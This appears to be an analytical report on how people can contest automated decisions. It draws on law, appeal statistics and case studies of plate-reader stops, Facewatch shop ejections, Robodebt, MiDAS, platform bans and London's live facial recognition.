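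British law has moved in a similar direction to the Commission's proposal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Organizations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means on most legal grounds, though strict limits remain when they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as such involvement, which could settle whether the officer's click does.

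The British police have similar duties but can skip them where this is necessary to avoid, for example, obstructing an inquiry or endangering public security. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as is practicable. This is better than no review, but the flagged person takes no part in it. A reviewer who looks at the driver's case will see the same list the officer saw. The car's return to its owner may be recorded only in another force's files, and the driver, who could have told the reviewer about it, doesn't know that there is a review.

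### How American courts weigh an appeal

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts largely follow *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, when deciding how much process someone is due. George Eldridge received disability benefits. After reviewing a questionnaire and reports from his doctors, officials wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled, gave their reasons and invited him to reply. He disagreed in writing, but they stopped the payments. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing first.

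The court ruled against him, and told judges to weigh three things:

- how important the interest at stake is to the person
- how likely the existing procedure is to get it wrong, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and administrative effort.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits without first holding a full hearing. The benefits didn't depend on financial need, the decision to stop them relied mainly on medical reports, and Eldridge could have a full hearing later and recover the lost payments if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

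Judges don't put numbers into this test, but its logic is that a safeguard is worth having if

(p₁ − p₂) × H > C,

where p₁ is the chance of an error without the safeguard, p₂ the chance with it, H the harm an error does, and C the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose a fraud model leads an agency to cut off 1,000 people a year, 100 of them wrongly. A $50 interview before each cut would catch half of the errors. The interviews would cost $50,000 and spare 50 people, or $1,000 for each person spared. Losing several months of income surely does more than $1,000 of harm, so the agency should hold the interviews.

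Finding p₁ and p₂ is difficult because the agency has the data on errors and may never have measured them. How much the interview helps also depends on the interviewer. If she defers to the software and catches only 2 of the 100 errors, each person spared will cost $25,000, and the safeguard will look wasteful even though it only needs a better interviewer.

American courts judge the stop of a driver mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, rather than under *Mathews*, and they do so after the stop has happened. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a camera misread one digit of a woman's plate, and officers held her at gunpoint without checking the plate properly. A federal appeals court let her claim go to a jury. A driver whose plate really is on the list would have a harder case, because officers can usually rely on such a list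 unless they have reason to doubt it.

Under the reasoning of *Paul v. Davis* (1976), a person who has merely been put on a watchlist may have no constitutional right to get off it. Police in that case had given shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man whom no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty or property, so he was not entitled to any process. Due process also binds only the government, so it does not protect people from a shop that compiles its own list.

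### How detailed should the right be?

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision but doesn't specify how. According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance suggests that the organization review the decision internally, but leaves the procedure open. They quote law professor Margot Kaminski, who asks whether a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide adequate process and fair results if nobody tells it what these are.

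The Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law from 1974, gives customers a detailed right to contest errors on credit card bills. A customer who finds an error has 60 days to report it in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. It has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to correct the bill or explain why it is right. In the meantime, it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report the customer as a late payer.

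The last rule is the most worth copying, because a slow review does much less damage if the finding has no effect until the review is over. In the driver's case, the police could mark the entry as disputed as soon as she complains, so that officers would check with the force that listed the car before stopping her. A thief could abuse this by complaining about a car he had just stolen, so the police would need to confirm that the complaint came from the registered owner. A detailed procedure is also less suited to disputes about whether a model's prediction was fair than to simple disputes about facts, such as whether a customer bought something.

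The right could also cover more than the result. The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu argues that people should be able to contest the whole decision-making process. On this view, a challenger needs to know which data the system used, what rules it applied to them, the context and consequences of the decision, and who is responsible. The driver could then contest the rule that keeps a plate on the list until someone remembers to remove it, whereas a right to contest only the result would let her get only her own plate removed.

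Lyons and colleagues studied what people outside academia expect, using public comments on a set of AI principles that the Australian government proposed in 2019. One principle said that people must be able to challenge "the use or output" of an algorithm that affects them. Of the 116 published submissions, the researchers analyzed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but generally saw it as a way to protect individuals. They also expected much the same procedures as for human decisions, with practical requirements such as accessibility.

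These submissions are weak evidence of what flagged people want. Only six of the 65 came from individuals and four from community organizations. Most of the others came from companies, industry associations, universities and researchers, some of whom will be handling appeals rather than filing them. That may be one reason they saw so little need for new procedures. But existing procedures assume that officials can explain their decisions, and officials who followed an automated score often can't do so.

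### Building the challenge into the system

An appeal starts after the harm is done. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research on how to make systems open to human intervention from the start, and found five features that help. On a network of plate cameras, they might look like this:

- Built-in safeguards against harmful behavior: before an alert reaches an officer, a second system checks whether the theft report is still open.
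- Interactive control over automated decisions: the officer at the roadside can mark the entry as wrong and add that the owner has the car back.
- Explanations of system behavior: the driver gets a slip that says which force listed the plate, when and why.
- Human review and intervention requests: the slip has a reference number and the address of someone who must reconsider the listing.
- Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties: an inspector can count how many stops resulted from outdated entries.

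A second system that checks the first would have helped the driver more than the other safeguards, because it would have prevented the stop. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that the second system should be outside the organization that runs the first, and that a human should review any case where the two disagree. The second system should also use different data, because two systems that read plates perfectly but share an outdated list will make the same errors.

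The framework also includes six practices for developers and operators, such as quality testing after deployment and third-party oversight. Alfrink and colleagues built it from papers published between 2016 and 2021 and call it preliminary. It is a good checklist, but they didn't test whether systems with these features make fewer mistakes or correct more of them.

The scholar Sarra argues that to contest a decision is to argue against it, so the person needs a justification to dispute and someone who will answer. A review button may therefore not be enough. If a driver complains that the car is hers, and a reviewer reads the complaint and sends back only "decision confirmed", the reviewer has intervened but has not replied to her point.

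### Faults that affect many people

Even a perfect appeal would correct only one driver's entry. If the police routinely forget to remove recovered cars from the list, thousands of other owners can expect the same stop, and the fault will remain because most of them won't complain. Critics of individual rights therefore prefer controls on the whole system, such as audits and pre-deployment impact assessments. American proposals have mostly taken this approach, while the GDPR combines it with individual rights.

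The objection is correct about individual appeals, but people can also bring appeals together. The Platform Work Directive lets unions and similar bodies go to court for several workers at once. It also requires platforms to give workers a private channel for contacting each other. By comparing notes, 200 suspended drivers may find that they all lost their accounts after the same software update, which would be hard for one driver to see alone.

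A complaint can also warn the operator about a fault. Suppose only 5 percent of the people police wrongly stop file a complaint. The chance that at least one complaint has arrived after n wrongful stops is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90 percent at 45 stops. If only 1 percent complain, reaching 90 percent takes about 230 stops. So a fault that affects thousands of people will produce a complaint early on, even if nearly everyone stays silent.

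When a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the Platform Work Directive requires the platform to look for the cause as well as settle the complaint. The platform must take steps to avoid such decisions in future and, if appropriate, change the system or stop using it. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive places no equivalent duty on police forces.

Complaints are a poor guide to who suffers most. If 10 percent of wrongly stopped drivers complain in a rich district and 1 percent in a poor one, the same number of errors will produce ten times as many complaints in the rich district. An operator who relies on complaints will fix the cameras in the rich district first. An auditor who checks a random sample of stops avoids this bias, because the sample includes drivers who never complained.

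## Do people who contest an automated finding get it corrected?

Some do, but few people contest a finding, and a successful challenge usually corrects one case without fixing the cause of the error. The table gives the available figures for shops, roads, benefits and online accounts.

| System | Findings | Challenges | Successes | Time | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facewatch cameras in British shops | Unknown | Unknown | A few reported cases | One day in the fastest reported case | An apology and a voucher for £25 to £150 |
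| Los Angeles police plate alerts, August and September 2025 | 5,911 plates | Unknown | Unknown, but 161 of the cars weren't stolen | An hour or more in two stops elsewhere | Release |
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 people | Unknown | At least 424 tribunal rulings | The scheme outlasted an early ruling by more than two years | Cancelled or repaid debt |
| MiDAS, Michigan | More than 62,784 fraud cases | Unknown | About 92% of appeals | Nearly nine years for compensation | Refund, and for some a share of $20 million |
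| Accounts with the AI company Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million bans | 398,000 | 42,000 | Unknown | Restored account |

### A shopper who was on no list

On 27 January 2026, according to Newswav, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave. The store used Facewatch, a facial recognition service that has its own database of recorded offenders and sends alerts to a manager to verify. Pavlyuk's BBC report, *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*, describes three members of staff approaching Rajah. One looked back and forth between him and a phone, then nodded to her colleagues. When Rajah asked for a reason, they pointed to a poster about facial recognition and told him to contact Facewatch.

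Facewatch wouldn't say whether he was in its database until he sent a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport. It then confirmed that he was not and referred him back to Sainsbury's, which apologized and offered a £75 voucher.

Both companies blamed the staff, saying the software had recognized another man who was in the database and in the shop at the same time, and the staff had approached Rajah instead. If so, the error happened at the human check meant to catch errors. The companies say the software is 99.98 percent accurate, but a figure for the software's matches would count this one as a success, because the man it recognized was in the database. A figure for how often staff eject the wrong person would be more useful to customers.

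Facewatch had a reason to check Rajah's identity, since otherwise anyone could find out whether a neighbor was on a list of suspected shoplifters. But he had to prove who he was only because the shop had sent him to a company that held nothing about him. The shop had the alert, and a manager could have looked at the picture again while Rajah was standing there.

In another case, staff at a B&M store in Cardiff had wrongly added a customer, Byron Long, to the watchlist as a shoplifter, so the software and the person checking it could both have worked correctly. According to the blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (SmarterArticles, 2026), security footage showed that he had paid for the one packet of cat treats he bought. B&M apologized and offered a £25 voucher, which he refused. The same post describes Ian Clayton, whom staff ejected from a Home Bargains store. He rang the number on the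 Facewatch poster and got a recorded instruction to send an email. He learned that someone had linked him to a theft only after he formally requested his data.

A second Sainsbury's customer, Matt Arnold, got a faster answer in August. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that Facewatch confirmed the mistake the next day, again blaming human error, and that Sainsbury's gave him £150 in vouchers. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that when a customer complains, it has Facewatch suspend the system in that store during the investigation. Suspending the system is a stronger response than most complaints get because it also protects other customers, and it gives the store a chance to retrain its staff.

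But the effect is local. After Rajah's complaint, Sainsbury's promised more training for managers at his store, and the similar mistake in August happened at a different one. We can't tell from these cases how common such mistakes are, because customers who leave without complaining aren't counted and we don't know how many alerts there were.

### A plate with two digits missing

On 28 June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a department store in Plymouth, Minnesota. Feder, a motoring journalist who was testing the car for a week, describes what happened to him and his wife in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*. Flock cameras had been alerting the police to the car for days.

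The mistake began in California, where someone at a photo shoot lost license plate 34 03 DTM. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* traces the police record to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which listed the plate as stolen and left out the two small digits in the middle. The entry in the FBI's national database was therefore 34 DTM, while the plate on Feder's car was 34 10 DTM.

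Flock's software produced an alert because it looks for the listed characters and ignores any others on the plate. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, by Schneier, quotes the company's explanation that police want partial matches because they may have only part of a plate at first. That is a good reason to report partial matches, but not to present them like complete ones. The photograph Flock sent to the police clearly showed the 10, but the officers missed it.

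Feder first tried to explain himself to the police with his hands up. He eventually reached someone at Jaguar Land Rover, which owned the car, and an officer spoke to them for about ten minutes. The police let him go after about an hour, but they couldn't correct the entry because only the agency that had made it could do that. An officer advised him to drive straight home and leave the car there, because police in the next town would get the same alert. Police were tracking four other cars with similar plates in Minnesota that week.

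Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) is another journalist's account of a stop caused by the same entry. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists three Colorado drivers whom police stopped repeatedly after officers mistakenly put their plates on a watchlist.

Feder later obtained the police report and the body camera video. In The Drive's *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes*, he says Flock's communications chief and the local police chief apologized. The police chief blamed the stop on human error and said Flock had done what it was asked to do. Flock said its software had worked as designed and that officers should compare the plate with the alert. By mid-July Feder believed the sheriff's department had corrected the entry, but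 he had no proof, and the department hadn't returned his calls.

*My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026) reports that the city council voted six to one in September to cancel its contract with Flock. By then, millions of people had read about Feder's case or watched the video, and the council also had other concerns about the cameras. An ordinary driver with the same evidence would probably have received an apology at most.

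### How often the list is wrong

The best figures on outdated plate entries come from *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. It examined alerts that cameras inside Los Angeles police cars issued for 5,911 different plates in August and September 2025. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles. In another 161 cases, they confirmed that the plate matched the list but later found that the vehicle wasn't stolen.

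Of the 498 cases with one of those two outcomes, the list was wrong in 161, or 32 percent. This figure is rough because officers recorded no action for most alerts, and the inspector general warned that the outcome data were incomplete. But the figures from Oak Park, Illinois, are similar. In a typical reporting period there, data problems led police to release the driver in at least a third of stops prompted by Flock alerts.

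404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats all 161 cases as traffic stops, but the inspector general doesn't say how many of those drivers the police stopped. The police replied that such errors generally happen because other police forces or vehicle owners are slow to clear a plate from the list. That may be true, but it doesn't help a driver who has to deal with the officer holding her.

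None of these 161 cases would count as a successful appeal, because the police discovered the errors themselves. Most would not count as camera errors either, because the cameras had read the plates correctly. The inspector general recommended a standard way of recording how each stop ends.

### Robodebt: 424 defeats that changed nothing

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with their annual income from tax records. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain. If the department wasn't satisfied with the explanation, it divided the annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

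Suppose a man earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses his job and claims benefits from January to June. He correctly reports no income for those months. Averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing, so he appears to have cheated. The method works only for people whose income never changes, and people who go on and off benefits are the least likely to be in that group.

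The law required the department to show that a debt existed, but in practice the man had to find payslips several years old, perhaps from an employer that had closed. If he couldn't, the department treated its estimate as correct.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

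Many people who appealed to Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal over the Robodebt scheme won. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says that the tribunal rejected the use of averaging in at least 424 cases. The minister's party had been in opposition at the time, but the figure comes from the royal commission that later investigated the scheme.

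The department did not appeal Carney's decisions to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have been public, and so avoided a ruling that would have applied to everyone else. According to The Canberra Times, the royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging.

Accepting defeat also cost the government little. The average debt was about A$4,000, so if the 424 debts were of average size, cancelling them cost roughly A$1.7 million out of A$1.73 billion, or 0.1 percent. In an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), Carney put the share of unlawful debts that reached the tribunal even lower, at 0.05 percent. The two figures may count cases differently, but by either one, fewer than one debt in a thousand reached the tribunal.

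In November 2019, a single case in a higher court, the Federal Court, led the government to concede that it couldn't base a debt on averaging alone, which hundreds of tribunal rulings had not done. The government had stopped the practice shortly before. Field says in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that most of the debts have since been cancelled or repaid. Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again.

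### MiDAS: fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency adopted similar software during a financial crisis. In 2010, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). Its new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $52 million and made fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from their employers. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, in its case a quarter of a year. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 each week. MiDAS would then send her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer had reason to check. If she didn't answer in time, the system could find that she had committed fraud, and the penalty could be four times the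 amount she supposedly owed.

Robodebt produced claims that people owed money, whereas MiDAS produced accusations of fraud. Fraud requires intent, which neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire can establish. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later admitted it had failed to have a human check the computer's conclusions. The software also examined old claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, some of the affected claims dated back to 2007, so people had to account for jobs they had left six years earlier.

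Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state auditor found only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The article calls this a 92 percent error rate, but the figure covers only people who appealed, who may have had stronger cases than the rest.

Michigan is unusual because the agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. SBAM, a small business association in the state, gives the results:

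| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% |

So about 44,000 uncontested fraud findings were wrong. Silence was not a reliable sign of guilt, because these errors made up more than two thirds of all uncontested findings. The reversal rate for appeals was also misleading, though less so, because it was higher than the error rate for uncontested findings. If both groups came from the same period, the overall error rate was between 70 and 92 percent.

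Investigators seem to have helped, but their findings were still wrong nearly half the time. The gap between 85 and 44 percent may exaggerate their effect, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to send to an investigator, and those cases may have included more real fraud to begin with.

Appeals didn't stop MiDAS, partly because many people never had a chance to file one. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to the people it accused, which prevented them from appealing on time. The judges who heard the appeals could only decide the case in front of them and couldn't order the agency to change the software or reopen similar cases.

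Group lawsuits achieved more, but slowly. Claimants filed a class action in 2015, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, according to the State of Michigan (2022). MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that a judge approved the payment in January 2024 and praised the lawyers for recovering at least as much as their clients had lost. But Michigan Public (2022) noted that some wrongly accused people would get nothing, because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken their money.

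### Eleven million banned accounts

Online platforms make far more automated findings than welfare agencies do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to let users contest a suspension. These platforms must also report, each in its own publication, the number of complaints they receive, the median time taken to decide them and the number of decisions reversed. The EU's central database of moderation decisions contains the platforms' reasons for restricting content or accounts, but not the results of later complaints.

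AI companies also ban users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of its chatbot, Claude, but the company publishes broader figures. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Figures for earlier periods come from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a January 2026 edition of the same page. The numbers of appeals and reversals for the second half of 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users.

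| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

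Between the last two periods, the number of bans grew about eightfold, the number of reversals grew about 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic's detection may have become three times less accurate, but reviewers may also have become more lenient, or more people with good cases may have appealed. Some of the reversals may concern bans from the previous period.

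The low appeal rate is just as hard to interpret, because the published figures don't separate users who were banned correctly from those banned by mistake. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service and for signing up from an unsupported country. A spammer who used a script to open 5,000 accounts and lost them all probably wouldn't file 5,000 appeals. A student whom the software banned by mistake might not appeal either, if switching to another company's chatbot was quicker.

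They also don't show how long an appeal takes. On its help page, Anthropic promises a reply "as soon as we can". A long wait matters more to someone who depends on the account for work than to a casual user.

### Why appeal figures don't reveal the error rate

In a hypothetical example, two platforms each ban 10,000 accounts and publish identical appeal statistics, but one makes 40 times as many mistakes as the other.

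| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Banned by mistake | 100 | 4,000 |
| Appeals from people banned by mistake | 60 | 60 |
| Appeals from people banned correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Bans reversed | 60 | 60 |
| **Published appeal rate** | **1%** | **1%** |
| **Published reversal rate** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **True error rate** | **1%** | **40%** |

Platform A tells every user about the ban and has a simple appeal form, so most of the people it wrongly bans appeal. Platform B sends its notices to old email addresses, and only 60 of the 4,000 people it wrongly bans appeal. Both platforms reverse most of the bans that are appealed, but neither is wrong about most of the bans it issues. Both also have low appeal rates, which would be a badly misleading sign of accuracy for B because so few of the people it wrongly bans appeal.

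More generally, let e be the share of findings that are wrong. Let a be the share of wrongly flagged people who appeal, b the share of correctly flagged people who appeal, and s the share of justified appeals that succeed. If reviewers never reverse a correct finding, then

appeal rate = ea + (1 − e)b

reversal rate = eas / (ea + (1 − e)b).

The operator publishes the two rates on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Many values of the error rate e fit the same published figures, so nobody can work it out without learning more about who appeals and how good the reviewers are.

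A low reversal rate can mean that reviewers are failing to correct mistakes. If Platform B replaced its reviewers with people who confirmed every ban, its reversal rate would fall from 60 percent to zero. This would look like an improvement, but 60 more innocent people would lose their accounts.

Appeal figures set some limits on the error rate. If all 42,000 of Anthropic's reversals in early 2026 were justified and concerned bans from the same period, at least 0.37 percent of those bans were mistakes. If the reviewers were also right to reject the other 356,000 appeals, at least 3.1 percent of the bans were correct. The figures give no information about the remaining 96.5 percent. Most of those bans may well have been justified, but that is a guess based on what spammers are like.

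People with a valid case may not receive notice, as in Michigan, or may lack evidence, as in Australia. An appeal may also cost more than it could recover. If contesting a $150 debt means losing a day's pay, paying it can be sensible. Carney describes benefit recipients as among the most vulnerable and stigmatized people in Australia, with high rates of poverty, disability and mental illness. They may be less able than most to spend months arguing with a government department.

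As with misused plate searches, measuring the rate of mistaken bans requires a random sample that includes bans nobody complained about. If an independent reviewer examined 400 randomly chosen bans and found 40 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 10 percent, give or take about three percentage points. A company that handles 398,000 appeals in six months could easily review 400 more cases.

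This is harder for a shop, which may have no record of the people its staff ejected. The shop would have to keep the picture from each alert and a picture of the person the staff approached, so that a reviewer could compare the two pictures. Innocent customers like Rajah might object to this or any other log that contains their picture.

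## Can human checks and outside inspection correct live facial recognition?

Sainsbury's staff ejected the wrong customer after a mistake in the human check that was supposed to prevent this. British police use the same kind of check for live facial recognition, but they publish more about their rules and results than shops do.

### A deployment from start to finish

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition since 2016. Holgate and Farbey, the judges in Shaun Thompson's case, describe its current policy, which dates from September 2024. The table follows one deployment under that policy and shows where someone could catch an error.

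| Step | What happens | Errors someone could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | An officer applies in writing, and an authorising officer decides whether the deployment is proportionate | A deployment with no good reason behind it |
| Watchlist | Staff select people from categories that fit the purpose, such as those wanted by the courts | An entry for someone who is no longer wanted |
| Threshold | The force sets the minimum similarity score, 0.64 since July 2024 | A setting that produces too many false alerts |
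| Alert | The software reports any face that scores above the threshold | None, because nobody has looked yet |
| Officer's check | A trained officer compares the two images | A match between people who look different |
| Stop | Officers talk to the person and make further inquiries | Mistaken identity, but only after stopping the person |
| Deletion | Faces without an alert go at once, the watchlist within 24 hours and video generally within 31 days | None, and later checks become harder |
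| Record | Officers log the deployment, and the force publishes results | A pattern across many deployments |

The policy allows three kinds of deployment: in a hotspot for crime or missing persons, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The purpose determines who can go on the watchlist.

Deleting the watchlist so quickly protects the people on it but limits investigations. If a man complains three days after a stop, nobody can retrieve the complete list the software searched.

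Thompson's stop, under an earlier policy, shows how an error can get past the officer's check even when the officer notices it. He was mistaken for his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson himself. The police let Thompson go only after reading about his brother on the Police National Computer and seeing a photo of Thompson's passport on his phone.

Under the current policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest, search or detention, and must not lead automatically to a stop. Yet "the general expectation" is that officers will approach the person, subject to the officer's check. These rules leave it unclear how much doubt is enough for an officer to let someone walk on.

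### What the cameras found

The Met's figures for the year to September 2025 include 962 arrests and, as the BBC reported, ten people whom the system falsely flagged. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, said over 3 million people were scanned. The force then tested cameras on street furniture such as lampposts in Croydon, south London, where over 470,000 people passed them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a separate trial by the British Transport Police.

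| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | No figure given |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | None directly | 1 |

The Met made about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned over the year, and one for every 2,700 in Croydon. Commuters were presumably counted again on each trip, so the number of different people scanned was smaller than the number of faces.

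The railway trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. At Croydon's rate, it would have produced more than 180. The software made only one false match in half a million faces, but a system can make few false matches and still find nobody on the watchlist. Perhaps few people on the watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the software missed them. The totals can't show which, because a miss leaves no record.

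The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also credits the Croydon pilot with reducing crime. The Met reported 10.5 percent less crime in the area than in the previous year, and 21 percent fewer offences linked to violence against women and girls. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because it doesn't compare the area with similar ones that had no cameras, where crime may also have fallen.

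### The police case

The arrest figures are better evidence for the technology. Officers stopped six of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025. They made 962 arrests, or about 160 for each wrongful stop. Officers searching a crowd from memory or a witness's description would probably do much worse.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that more than a quarter of the people arrested using the technology that year were involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. Of the more than 1,400 people arrested since its use began, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. The police would eventually have found some of them anyway, but finding a violent suspect months earlier may prevent another attack.

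The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it can't "keep pace with criminals through technology". The force also has a tight budget, and cameras let a few officers look for thousands of people at once.

Big Brother Watch replies that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The software may still have identified them correctly, because the watchlist can include people who are only subject to court orders. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops don't count as false alerts. People will disagree about whether those stops were worthwhile or harassment, and an officer comparing two photographs can't settle that because it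 depends on who belongs on the watchlist.

### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, although only about one in seven Londoners is Black. One possible reason is where the cameras are used. Research by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with higher-than-average Black populations, such as Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40 percent of residents are Black.

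Location alone is unlikely to explain the result. Suppose that 40 percent of all the faces scanned were Black, which is probably too high, and that everyone had the same chance of a false alert. The probability that at least eight of ten false alerts would concern Black people is then

45 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6² + 10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about one in 80.

The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference by race when it tested the Met's system in 2023, but it used recorded footage. The watchlist could also be responsible. False alerts usually pair people who look alike, so a list with a disproportionate number of Black faces will produce more false alerts about Black passers-by, even if the software is equally good at every comparison. Ten cases alone are too few to separate these explanations, but the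 Met could help by publishing the ethnic makeup of its watchlists.

### How good is the officer's check?

Supporters of live facial recognition often say that a human makes the decision. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, says in the Home Office's announcement that the cameras will make people safer with "a real police officer making the final decision" and proper legal safeguards.

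The Met's figures suggest that this check prevents fewer than half of false alerts from leading to police contact. Officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged in the annual figures. For a slightly different period, from January to 10 October 2025, Holgate and Farbey report 12 false alerts, of which four led to no contact with the police. Officers may not have rejected all four of those alerts, because they sometimes lose people in a crowd.

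The earlier *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, followed officers more closely, examining 42 alerts from six deployments. Officers rejected 16 of the alerts and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, and 14 of them, nearly two thirds, were the wrong person. The officers' check therefore did some good but still let many false matches through. The report described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to act on an alert unless they saw a reason not to. The software has improved greatly since then, but people presumably haven't become better at comparing faces.

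Laboratory experiments help explain why the human check is weak. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, after telling them what a highly accurate system had decided. Across five experiments, participants were more accurate when they saw the system's answers, but still less accurate than the system alone. They failed to correct many of its errors, including errors on pairs that people usually find easy, and overruled many of its correct answers.

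In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin had more than 300 volunteers rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a decision that the faces did or did not match. These volunteers were just as good as the others at telling matching pairs from non-matching pairs, but seeing a "match" decision made them more inclined to say "match" themselves. An alert can therefore bias even an officer who looks carefully.

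Errors are also harder for human checkers to catch when they are rare. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014), Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger compared a task in which half of the pairs showed different people with one in which only a tenth did. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when these were rare, even if they could take a second look. False alerts at the Met were rarer still, at 2.1 percent of all alerts in 2024 up to 10 September.

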